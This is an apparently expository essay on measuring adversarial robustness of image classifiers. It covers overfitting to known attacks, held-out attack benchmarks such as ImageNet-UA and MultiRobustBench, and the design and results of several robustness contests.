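Suppose accuracy measured under the attack rises from 50% to 62% while robust accuracy rises from 45% to 47%. The measured accuracy was 5 points too high for the old model and is 15 points too high for the new one, whether or not the developers intended this.

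In practice, nobody knows either model's true robust accuracy. If another attack within the same budget reduces the new model's accuracy to 49%, its score of 62% is at least 13 points too high. This doesn't prove overfitting, because the old model's 50% may be just as inflated. Running the other attack on both models gives a fair indication, but a proof would also need a certified lower bound on the old model's robust accuracy.

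### Problems that resemble it

Developers can overfit to the test images by publishing whichever version of a model happened to do best on them. Such a model scores lower when the same attack is run on new images. A model that has overfitted to the attack would pass this check, because the attack fails just as often on the new images.

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising during long adversarial training while robust accuracy on other images falls. An evaluator can detect this with the same attack used in training by running it on images outside the training set, as leaderboards do.

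Developers can legitimately design a model to resist only one kind of change to its input. If they claim robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and the model has it, failure on warped or foggy images does not show overfitting, because their claim didn't cover such images.

### How a model comes to overfit

The most direct way to overfit to a known attack is to train on the examples it generates. In the extreme case, called catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on one-step attacks can lose its robustness to multi-step ones. Training on PGD examples seems much safer, because AutoAttack found few adversarial examples for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network that a single run of Auto-PGD had missed.

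Developers can also disable an attack's search for adversarial examples without training on the examples it produces. For instance, multiplying the last layer's outputs by a large constant can be enough to stop PGD with cross-entropy loss.

Selection is harder to notice. Suppose a training run produces 20 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with the same robust accuracy, and the attack's overestimate varies among them with a standard deviation of one point. If the variation is roughly normal, the best-scoring checkpoint will on average be about 1.9 points above the mean, and that is the one the developers will publish. Choosing it on a separate set of images doesn't solve this, because the attack tends to overestimate the same checkpoints on both sets. Pan and Yao chose their checkpoints with PGD and then reported AutoAttack as well, which helps to the extent that the two attacks make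 different mistakes. (Selection through repeated submissions can wear out even a hidden test.)

### What an organiser can hold out

Held-out attacks come in three kinds, and each tests a different claim:

- Another algorithm under the same threat model. The developers know the distance and the budget but not the search method. This tests their own claim, because any adversarial example within the budget counts against it.
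- Another kind of perturbation, such as warping the picture. This tests whether robustness carries over to changes the developers didn't prepare for.
- A secret implementation. The general method may be well known, but the developers don't have the code or the settings. This tests whether a score depended on details of the public code.

A secret implementation can also use a new algorithm or a new kind of perturbation, and then a low score has several possible explanations.

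*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "knowledge set" for the attacks that developers could use when building a model. With full knowledge, this set is the same as the set of test attacks. With partial knowledge, it contains only some of the test attacks, and with no knowledge, the two sets don't overlap. Most tests of unforeseen attacks are cases of partial knowledge.

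Some tests hold out much less than a whole attack. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) studies detectors for adversarial patches, which are small regions of an image that an attacker may alter freely. In its "unseen" setting, the patches in the test images differ from those in the training images. Detecting new patches is weaker evidence of robustness than detecting a new kind of perturbation.

### ImageNet-UA

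Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built the benchmark ImageNet-UA for developers who know the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The version of 2020 tests their models with six other attacks:

- ℓ1 changes the colour values within an ℓ1 budget.
- Elastic warps the picture by shifting its pixels along a smooth field.
- JPEG changes the numbers in a compressed version of the picture and then converts it back.
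- Fog controls an algorithm that draws fog.
- Snow sets the brightness and direction of snowflakes.
- Gabor covers the picture with a striped noise pattern and adjusts features such as the direction of the stripes.

All six attacks use gradients to find a harmful distortion instead of drawing one at random. In the Snow attack, for instance, the search made the flakes fainter, which fooled the classifier better than heavy random snow did.

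The attacks measure distortion in different units, so Kang and colleagues calibrate each one against specialists, which are networks adversarially trained on that attack. For each attack, the range of distortion sizes starts where a specialist's accuracy is within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network scores on unaltered images. It ends where the specialist's accuracy drops below 25% or people can no longer recognise the pictures. Within this range, they double the size repeatedly and keep the six sizes at which the specialists' accuracies are closest to those for the ℓ∞ attack. For Gabor, doubling from 6.25 to 3,200 gives ten candidates.

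The score for one attack, called UAR (unforeseen attack robustness), compares the model M with the best specialist at each of the six sizes:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack, and ATA (adversarial training accuracy) is the best accuracy any specialist reached at that size. If the model's six accuracies add up to 280 and the specialists' to 420, UAR is 66.7. According to OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the first version, a score near 100 means the model does about as well as one whose developers knew the attack. mUAR is the mean of the six UARs.

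Testing at several distortion sizes is necessary because results at a single size can mislead. An ℓ2-trained network in the study seemed to resist small elastic distortions well, but tests with larger ones showed that its ℓ2 robustness had not transferred to elastic distortions.

Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's labels. The results for ℓ∞ training, with the training budget in steps out of 255:

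| ℓ∞ budget in training | Clean accuracy | UAR for ℓ∞ | mUAR, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a training budget of 4, the ℓ∞ score and the held-out score rise together. From 4 to 16, the ℓ∞ score rises by another 17 points, but the held-out score falls by almost 5. An ℓ∞ leaderboard would therefore rank the network trained at 16 first, even though the network trained at 4 does better against the other attacks. Lower clean accuracy may explain part of the fall, but it can't explain all of it, because an ℓ2-trained network with 76.8% clean accuracy reached an mUAR of 50.7.

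Kang and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ training at large budgets fits ℓ∞ distortions heavily at the expense of generalisation. That description is fair, but the table doesn't establish overfitting to a particular attack. The network trained at a budget of 16 may really be more robust to ℓ∞ changes and less robust to fog and warping. Checking this would require running a different ℓ∞ attack.

AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits and uses no adversarial examples, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2. The model's ℓ∞ score rose only from 2.7 to 6.1, so an ℓ∞ leaderboard would have shown little of the improvement.

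### The 2023 revision

A 2023 revision of the same paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, increased the number of attacks to 19, of which 18 were their own. Eight form the core test. Four of these are updated versions of JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor. Of the other four, Wood overlays tree rings, Glitch shifts the colours in horizontal bars, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons and Pixel makes the picture blocky. Developers may tune their defences on the remaining 11 attacks.

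The new score, UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy), is simpler than mUAR. It is the model's plain average accuracy over the set **A** of eight core attacks, each at one medium size:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf{A}}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Without specialists in the formula, a low UA2 could mean that the pictures have become unrecognisable. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this by asking people to label them. Four raters per picture, by majority vote, were right on 95.4% of the unaltered pictures and 91.2% of the attacked ones. The weakest result was 80.2% for Glitch, where they judged 16% of the pictures corrupted or ambiguous. The models did far worse than people:

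| ImageNet model | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ PGD, 4/255 | UA2 | Worst core attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

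Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, because it gives the ResNet-50 a UA2 of 13.9% against 10.0% for ℓ∞ training. For these two networks, the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, under which the ℓ2-trained network scores 39.7% and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, they score 10.2% and 10.4%. The order of the top two models also depends on a single attack. DINOv2, a large vision network pretrained without labels, leads the ℓ∞-trained ViT-base by about two points, but without Kaleidoscope it would trail by about three.

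An average over held-out attacks thus depends heavily on which attacks the organiser picked. Kaufmann and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as expected accuracy over a distribution of attackers, but nobody knows that distribution, and giving eight attacks equal weight is a convention. Results for individual attacks are more informative than their mean.

DINOv2's lead is also suspect because its accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD barely falls as the budget grows, from 16.7% at 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255. Over the same range, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 falls from 46.8% to 23.9%. When Kaufmann and colleagues added the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.0% at every budget. At 4/255, the same attacks lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 38.9% to 33.8%.

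All eight core attacks introduce new kinds of perturbation, but they also search with PGD, using it to adjust the snowflakes or polygons instead of the colour values directly. DINOv2's score of 27.7% may therefore be inflated for the same reason as its 15.3%, though somebody would have to run stronger versions of the eight attacks to know.

### MultiRobustBench

MultiRobustBench turned tests of this kind into a public leaderboard for CIFAR-10. It uses nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all, on 16 models:

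- ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with targeted Auto-PGD and FAB as the search methods;
- ReColor, which shifts colours, and StAdv, which moves pixels by small distances;
- Elastic and two JPEG attacks from Kang and colleagues' work;
- attacks limited by LPIPS, a distance that estimates how different two pictures look to a person.

None of the models had trained on all of these. Like UAR, the main metric compares a model with specialists. If acc(f, P) is the accuracy of model f under attack P, and acc*(P) is that of a small network trained on P, the competitiveness ratio (CR) has an average and a worst-case form:

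$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\operatorname{mean}_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(f,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(f,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

The highest average score was 67.76, from a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with extra data. The highest worst-case score of any model was 3.30. Scores are relative to a specialist's accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, so at least one of the 180 attacks reduced that model's accuracy to 3.3% or less, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten labels.

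The models that came first, second and third in the worst-case ranking were fourth, fifth and sixth in the average ranking, and they had the lowest clean accuracies on the leaderboard.

A worst case over 180 attacks is a severe test, because one attack type at its greatest strength can determine the score. It also differs from AutoAttack's per-image worst case, which would be lower still. I think the results by attack type are more informative than the very low worst-case scores. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest, and even the best model against Elastic averaged only 38.48% of the specialists' accuracy.

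The other metric, the stability constant, measures how abruptly accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. The difficulty s(P) of an attack is the specialist's error rate. The constant is

$$\max\;\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(f,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(f,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

where P₁ is an attack the developers knew, P₂ is any attack in the test, and the two difficulties differ by at most 3 points. A low value is good. The leader on average CR has a stability constant of 1,901.25. Values of this size can arise when two attacks have almost the same difficulty. If accuracy differs by 40 points and difficulty by 0.02, the ratio is 2,000.

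I would not rank models by this constant. The model in third place in the worst-case ranking has a value of only 1.75, but its knowledge set covers just one in 181 attacks, apparently only the unaltered image. With so few pairs to compare, a large jump is less likely to appear.

Dai and colleagues also trained ResNets on LPIPS attacks. The smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher competitiveness ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, so larger networks may overfit more to the attacks used in training. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio, because robustness to elastic attacks got worse. A leaderboard that tested only the training attack would not show either effect.

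### Attacks that appear after deployment

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) considers developers who release a model, later learn of a new attack and then have a grace period to update the model. Its standard allows a higher error rate during the grace period than after it. The updated model must resist the old attacks as well as the new one.

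Simply fine-tuning on the new attack makes the model lose some of its robustness to the old ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues add a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's logits. They justify it with a bound on the difference between a model's losses under two attacks. If C₁ and C₂ are the sets of changed images that the attacks allow, and z(x) is the vector of logits for image x, then with high probability

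$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;\frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\|z(x')-z(x_i)\|_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\|z(x')-z(x_i)\|_2\Big)+D$$

Here c depends on how fast the loss can change, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images n grows. If neither attack can move the logits far, the two losses must be similar. But before a new attack appears, developers can only reduce the term for the attack they know. The bound then gives no guarantee for the new attack, and whether the penalty carries over to it has to be tested experimentally.

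Those experiments look encouraging. When ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor attacks arrived in sequence, the penalty improved accuracy against the union of the attacks by 5.48%. The study also uses the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA for both testing and fine-tuning. This is sensible, but if a model is fine-tuned on Snow or Wood, its accuracy against those attacks doesn't measure robustness to unforeseen ones. Kang and colleagues had advised against training on their six attacks for this reason, but they published the code, so the attacks stay held out only if developers choose not to train on them.

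### Does the argument for holding attacks out work?

The case for held-out attacks rests on four premises:

1. Developers can raise a model's score under a known attack without making the model correspondingly more robust.
2. They can't do the same for an attack they don't know.
3. The held-out attack finds adversarial examples that the known attack misses.
4. The held-out attack tests the claim that the leaderboard score is supposed to support.

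If all four are true, a model that owes its score to overfitting will do badly under the held-out attack.

Ample evidence shows that models can withstand known attacks without being robust. One-step adversarial training is the clearest example, and models trained with logit squeezing similarly withstood PGD with its default settings.

Keeping the held-out attack secret only partly protects the test, because attacks share components. Saturated logits stop a secret PGD attack with cross-entropy just as they stop a public one, so developers can defeat an attack they have never seen. A private version with a different step size or different random starts would not help. The organiser needs an attack that searches differently, for example with another loss or without gradients. Square Attack was public, but it exposed the weakness of Xiao and colleagues' model because it searches without gradients.

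The main problem with the argument for held-out attacks is that the secret attack may be weak. A weak secret attack gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy than a strong public one. If an organiser had published Auto-PGD and kept plain PGD secret, DINOv2 would have scored 0.0% on the public test and 15.3% on the secret one. Kaufmann and colleagues also compared search methods on the same kinds of distortion. UA2 was 74.1% under a random search with 1,000 tries per image and 7.2% under the gradient-based search.

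A weak attack can reverse a ranking. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied their distortions without optimising them, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and the ℓ∞-trained one 40.6%. With optimisation, they scored 1.6% and 10.0%.

The gap between a public and a held-out score doesn't measure overfitting by itself, because a stronger held-out attack will lower every model's accuracy. The organiser should first run both attacks on reference models that nobody tuned against either of them. Suppose these models usually score 4 points higher under the held-out attack than under the public one, and a submission scores 6 points lower. That 10-point difference is worth investigating, though an unusual architecture could also cause it.

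A held-out attack tests a robustness claim only if the claim's threat model includes that attack. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 in the 2023 revision scores 38.9% under ℓ∞ PGD and 11.8% under Elastic. These scores are consistent because warping an image can change colour values by far more than the ℓ∞ budget allows. But the Elastic score contradicts any claim that the model is robust if the claim doesn't specify a threat model.

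Kang and colleagues point out that real attackers don't keep to a declared threat model. Their example is advertisers who altered the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. Someone who plans to deploy the model should therefore care about the Elastic result. But it belongs in a separate column, because subtracting it from the ℓ∞ score would penalize developers for lacking robustness they never claimed.

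### The cost of secrecy

Keeping an attack secret makes results hard to replicate. Other researchers can't check it for bugs or confirm that it stays within the budget. Developers whose model scores badly can't find out why, and nobody can tell whether the organiser ran the attack equally hard on every submission.

An organiser can solve part of this problem simply by releasing the adversarial images and their originals without the code that made them. Anyone with the model can then check that the changes are within the budget and that the model gets the images wrong. This works only for the attack's successes, because if the attack failed, no image can show whether the model was robust or the search was poor. Releasing images during a contest also lets developers train on them.

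It is usually better to keep the attack secret until the contest closes and then publish it with its settings and its results on every image, so that other researchers can rerun it and developers can study their failures. The organiser could also publish a cryptographic hash of the code at the start to prove later that the attack hadn't changed.

While the contest runs, the organiser should keep showing the public score next to the held-out one. If both attacks use the same threat model, the organiser can also publish worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks. A weak secret attack can't raise this score above the public one. If the attacks use different kinds of perturbation, the scores should stay separate. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021)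 does something similar for a single defence, listing accuracy under training attacks and unseen attacks in separate columns, with one mean for the unseen attacks and another for all attacks.

Once a held-out attack is published, it is a known attack, and the next contest needs a new one. Designing one takes a lot of work if it has to be a new kind of perturbation as elaborate as Snow or Kaleidoscope. A new search method for an existing threat model probably takes less work, and it is also the kind of held-out attack that can show that an ℓ∞ score is wrong.

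## Scoring submissions on the organiser's server

A held-out attack stays held out only if someone other than the developers runs it. Under server-side scoring, developers submit their models, and the organiser evaluates and scores them. Some of the benefits come from the organiser running the attack, and others from keeping parts of the test secret. A small invented leaderboard shows the difference.

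### One submission, step by step

Suppose the leaderboard accepts the weights (the trained parameters) of an image classifier and returns its accuracy on unaltered images, under FGSM and under PGD. A team sends in a network, and the server does the following:

1. It loads the weights into its own copy of the network's code and rejects the file if they don't fit.
2. It runs the network on 1,000 images. The network labels 871 correctly.
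3. It runs FGSM with a budget of 8/255, using the network's own gradients. The network still labels 540 images correctly.
4. It runs PGD with 50 steps of 2/255 and five random starts. The network withstands all five searches on 462 images.
5. It publishes 87.1%, 54.0% and 46.2%.

The team had expected 58% accuracy under PGD because it had measured that itself. Its version of PGD took ten steps of 0.5/255 from the unaltered image, so it never moved a colour value by more than 5/255. The team's figure was 12 points higher than the server's, though nobody had cheated.

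For each part of the test, the organiser can fix it for everyone and can also decide to keep it secret:

| Part of the test | Benefit of fixing it | Further benefit of keeping it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code and settings | No team gains from a bug or a weak setting | Developers can't tune a model against the attack |
| Budget | All scores refer to the same threat model | None, since developers must know what they are claiming |
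| Images | No team can pick an easy subset | Developers can't train on the images or store their labels |
| Random seeds | No team can rerun the attack until it gets a lucky score | Developers can't prepare a model for particular starting points |

The result in the middle column doesn't depend on secrecy. An organiser could publish the attack, the images and the seeds, and the team would still get 46.2% instead of 58%. Anyone with the weights could then repeat the test. RobustBench works this way when its organisers rerun AutoAttack on a submitted model.

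Some problems survive both measures. If a network's logits saturate, for instance, PGD with cross-entropy fails whether the attack is public or secret.

When teams submit only weights, the server supplies the network's code, so they can't add a rounding step, a random component or a stored copy of the test images. But this also rules out new kinds of defence. Organisers who want new defences have to accept whole programs, and then they have no standard way to compute gradients. In the two contests that accepted defences as programs, attacks therefore had to work without the submitted model's gradients.

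### The NIPS 2017 contest

In 2017, Kurakin and colleagues ran a contest for NIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which teams submitted attacks and defences as programs. The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks, of which 91 were untargeted and 65 targeted. The organisers gave participants 1,000 images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final. They ran it as follows:

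1. They divided the 5,000 images into batches of 100 and drew a budget for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.
2. They ran every attack on every batch and told it the batch's budget. Targeted attacks also received a target label for each image.
3. They projected the altered images back into the budget, so an attack gained nothing by exceeding it.
4. They ran every defence on every altered image and counted the correct labels.

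Each program ran in a container, a software environment isolated from the organisers' systems and the outside world, and had 500 seconds per batch. A defence got no point for an image it failed to label in time.

The attacks could not query the defences. An attack program received only clean images and a budget, so its developers had to make adversarial examples using networks already available to them and hope these would transfer to the defences. This saved a lot of computation, because each attack produced only one set of images for all 107 defences.

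A defence's score was its average accuracy over all images and all attacks that had processed every image. For a set of attacks A, N images xₖ with labels yₖ and a defence d:

$$\mathrm{score}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,d(a(x_k))=y_k\,\big]$$

The winner gave 691,044 correct labels and scored 0.953164, which implies a total of 725,000 altered images. That is 5,000 images for each of 145 attacks, so 11 of the 156 attacks apparently crashed or ran out of time on at least one batch.

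After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also computed each defence's accuracy under the single attack that hurt it most:

| Rank | Team | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
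| 56 | Baseline, ensemble adversarial training | 77.3% | 1.9% |

TSAIL's average hardly reflects the attack that broke its defence. Each of the 145 attacks has a weight of about 0.7%, and without that attack TSAIL would have averaged 95.9% instead of 95.3%. A defence could therefore have won with no robustness against one of the attacks.

All the altered images stayed within the budget, so every figure in the table is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the contest's mixture of budgets. TSAIL's robust accuracy was therefore at most 11.8%, and its accuracy against the worst attack on each image might have been much lower. The 95.3% instead estimates how well the defence would do against an attack picked at random from those submitted.

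Many of those attacks were similar. The top teams mostly ran iterated versions of FGSM on several public networks at once, and their lists of networks overlap heavily. TSAIL's defence was a second network that removed adversarial noise before classification. The team had trained it on 20,000 ImageNet pictures distorted by FGSM and iterated FGSM, which are closely related to the attacks used in the final.

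An average also gives every opponent equal weight. Team iwiwi trained a network to turn clean pictures directly into adversarial ones, and its attack came fourth. The same attack came first in an outside analysis modelled on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages. The team attributes this to the attack's strength against good defences.

The worst-attack column would have been a better basis for the ranking, but it depends on whether anyone happened to submit an attack that suited a particular defence. Moraes's entry randomly perturbed each image and then passed it to a public adversarially trained network. Several attackers had targeted that network with full knowledge of its parameters, but didn't know about the random step. The 53.6% is still only an upper bound, and an attacker who knew about the random step might have lowered it.

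### From 95.3% to 77.3%

Tramèr and colleagues had trained the public network behind Moraes's entry by ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks as well as on the network being trained. In the first development round, the model scored 95.3% and ranked first of 70 entries, more than five points ahead of the second. The baseline trained by the same method scored 77.3% in the final.

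The two are almost certainly the same model. Tramèr and colleagues describe their entry as an Inception-ResNet v2 network that served as a baseline defence, and the organisers' table of final results lists a baseline with that architecture and training method. Team iyswim built its defence on the published weights, whose file name carries the date 18 August 2017, shortly after the first round. It gives 77.3% as the score of ensemble adversarial training without its own additions. (The winner's 95.3% in the final is a coincidence and belongs to TSAIL's model.)

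At least three other things had changed between the two scores:

- **The attacks.** Teams had two more months to improve them, and all three tracks improved from round to round.
- **The images.** The development rounds used the 1,000 images that participants already had, and the final used the 5,000 secret ones.
- **Access to the model.** Tramèr and colleagues published it after the first round, so attackers could compute its gradients.

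The 18-point drop can't be divided exactly among these causes, but an experiment by the erko team suggests that publication mattered a great deal. The team attacked the same kind of network with a budget of 16/255, using images made on different sets of source networks:

| Networks used to make the attack images | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One ordinary Inception v3 | 10.6% |
| Seven ordinary networks | 23.8% |
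| Four adversarially trained networks, including the target | 94.4% |
| The same four, with a median filter added to the target | 30.6% |

The error rate was four times as high when the attacker had the target's parameters as in the attack on seven ordinary networks. A median filter, which smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, restored most of the accuracy. The attacker had not accounted for the filter, so this recovery too may reflect ignorance of the defence more than any robustness. In the final, many teams added a similar defence to the published network, and the attackers could not query the defended network to find out what had been added.

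Scores from the contest are also a poor guide to performance on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The organisers collected photographs that were not in any public dataset, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. This process favoured pictures that are easy for classifiers to label. Tramèr and colleagues' model got 97.9% of the unaltered pictures right, compared with 79.8% on the ImageNet test set.

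### Letting attacks query the model

In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) plan a contest that would remove the main weakness of the 2017 one. They argue that it is much easier to defend a model against attacks made without any access to it than against attacks aimed at it. In their contest, an attack could send the model up to 1,000 altered versions of each image and see the labels it returned, but not its scores or gradients.

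The contest had no fixed budget. Each attack tried to find the smallest change, in ℓ2 distance, that made the model wrong, and a model scored well if the attacks needed large changes. If A₅ is the set of the five best attacks at the time and a(x, m) is the image that attack a finds for image x and model m, the model's score is

$$\mathrm{score}(m)=\operatorname*{median}_{x}\;\min_{a\in A_5}\;\lVert a(x,m)-x\rVert_2$$

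Taking the minimum scores each image by the worst case over the five attacks, which is a clear improvement on the 2017 average. Brendel and colleagues chose the median to limit the influence of outliers, but it can hide a model's weakness on some images. Suppose the smallest changes that fool model A on five images are 0.1, 0.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0, and those for model B are 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. Model A ranks higher, with a median of 1.5 against 1.4, although tiny changes fool it on two of the five images.

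An attack that sends queries has to run separately against each model, so testing all pairs would have taken too much computation. The organisers planned to score new submissions against only the top five opponents and to update these five at regular intervals. If the five attacks had stayed the same for four months, developers could have tuned their models to them. In each update, half of the entries would drop out after a test on ten images, half of the rest after a test on 20, and so on, until ten models and ten attacks remained for a full test. With only ten images, the first cut could easily have removed a good entry by chance.

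Brendel and colleagues give the renewal interval as two weeks in three places and four weeks in another. Two weeks seems more likely, because they also describe eight sets of images for intermediate evaluations, and the four-month contest had room for eight two-week rounds. All of these images were to stay secret, and the final was to use 500 images that no earlier round had used. Teams could submit one entry per track a day, which slows down anyone tuning a model to the leaderboard's scores.

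### Rules that stop a program from cheating

Once programs can exchange queries and answers, a defence can avoid losing without being robust. Brendel and colleagues set rules that block several ways of doing this, although they explain only some of the rules.

Every model had to be stateless, so its answer could depend only on the image it was classifying. A model with memory could store the original image when an attack first sent it, then repeat its first answer for any similar image. The attack would fail, but the same altered image would fool the model if it arrived without the original. The organisers planned to check that a model's answers didn't depend on earlier queries.

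Models also had to be deterministic, always returning the same label for the same image. An attack that uses only labels finds the boundary between two labels by testing which side slightly different images fall on. If the model sometimes answers at random, the attack misplaces the boundary. Brendel and colleagues don't give this as the reason for the rule, but they note that noise inside a model easily stops most attacks from working. Fixed noise was allowed, and one of their baseline models used it.

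The time limits worked together. A model had 40 milliseconds per image, and an attack had 900 seconds for a batch of ten images. Ten images with 1,000 queries each take the model at most 400 seconds, which leaves the attack at least 500 seconds for its own calculations. If a model could take 100 milliseconds per image, the queries alone would need 1,000 seconds and the attack would run out of time. When an attack failed, the organisers entered a uniform grey picture as its result, which is usually far from the original. Without a limit, a slow model could therefore have earned a high score by stalling. (The limits also kept the computing bill down, the reason Kurakin and colleagues give for theirs.)

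Any legitimate image that a model failed to classify counted as an adversarial example, so crashing did not protect a model either. In the 2017 contest, the organisers instead scored attacks only against defences that had processed every image, so that attackers would neither gain nor lose by crashing a defence.

Network isolation meant that each model could communicate only with the attack it was facing, through a narrow interface. A program with an internet connection could have sent the secret images to its developers or obtained the right labels from a person. Two programs from the same team could have used an open connection to share the model's gradients. Even with isolation, a team with entries in two tracks could still collude by training its model to fail on a faint pattern that only its own attack adds. This would lower the model's score, but it could raise the attack's if the model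 reached the top five.

### What the query contest rewarded

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) describes the winning defence, TRADES, which trains a network to classify ordinary images correctly and to give similar outputs for an image and its altered version. Zhang, Xing and colleagues report that TRADES came first among about 2,000 submissions and beat the next entry by 11.41% in mean ℓ2 distance. The plan had specified the median, and the example with models A and B shows that the mean and median can give different rankings.

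TRADES also did well in tests outside the contest. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with it and measured 56.43% accuracy under white-box PGD with 1,000 steps and a budget of 0.031. The winning method of 2017 fell to 0% under white-box PGD. This fits the idea that queries make a contest harder to win with a fragile model, but two winners are very little evidence, and Zhang and colleagues tested their own method.

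The limit of 1,000 queries still made the attacks much weaker than they could have been. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) describes the method that took second place among the targeted attacks. It builds on the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture of the target class and moves it step by step towards the original picture, checking each time that the model still gives the target label. The Boundary Attack tries random directions, while Brunner and colleagues favour smooth patterns, concentrate on regions where the two pictures differ and use gradients from a substitute network as a hint.

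They tested several attacks on an undefended ImageNet classifier, counting an attack as successful if it produced the target label within a set ℓ2 distance:

| Attack | Success with 1,000 queries | Success with 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on a substitute network | 8% | 9% |
| Boundary Attack | 3% | 33% |
| Brunner and colleagues' version | 10% | 85% |

The model has no defence, yet the best of these attacks failed on 90% of the images with 1,000 queries. The percentages don't carry over to the contest, which used smaller images and fewer classes, and untargeted attacks are easier. But the distances the server measured are probably well above the smallest changes that would have fooled the models. The table also shows that attacks that rely on transfer are a poor test by themselves, because more queries hardly help if the images made on the substitute network don't fool the target.

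### Publishing the defence and collecting attacks

An organiser can instead publish a defended model and rank the attacks that others submit against it. Mądry and colleagues did this in public challenges for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Anyone with the model can verify a successful attack. The model also gets far more attention than a typical contest entry, because every attacker works on it.

*Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger contest, held for the computer-vision conference CVPR, that combined published and secret defences. More than 1,600 teams submitted code for white-box attacks, which the organisers ran against 15 adversarially trained models: 13 for CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and two for ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. The best 100 teams then faced another 15 models, which the organisers kept secret so that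 nobody could adapt an attack to them. The best 20 went on to a final with the same secret models and ten times as many images.

An attack's score was the error rate it caused, averaged over the models:

| Team | 15 models of the first stage | 15 secret models | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| green hand | 52.53% | 50.93% | 1.60 |
| UM-SIAT | 52.39% | 50.65% | 1.74 |
| S3L | 52.13% | 50.56% | 1.57 |
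| BorderLine | 52.40% | 50.69% | 1.71 |
| Kanra | 52.18% | 50.65% | 1.53 |
| BalaBala2020 | 51.89% | 50.55% | 1.34 |

In the final, the six scores lay between 50.9% and 51.1%. All six attacks did worse on the secret models than on the first-stage models. The secret models may have been more robust, and the attacks may also have overfitted to the first-stage models. Since the drops are so similar, greater robustness probably explains most of the difference. But these six teams did best on the secret models, so the table can't show how severe the worst overfitting was.

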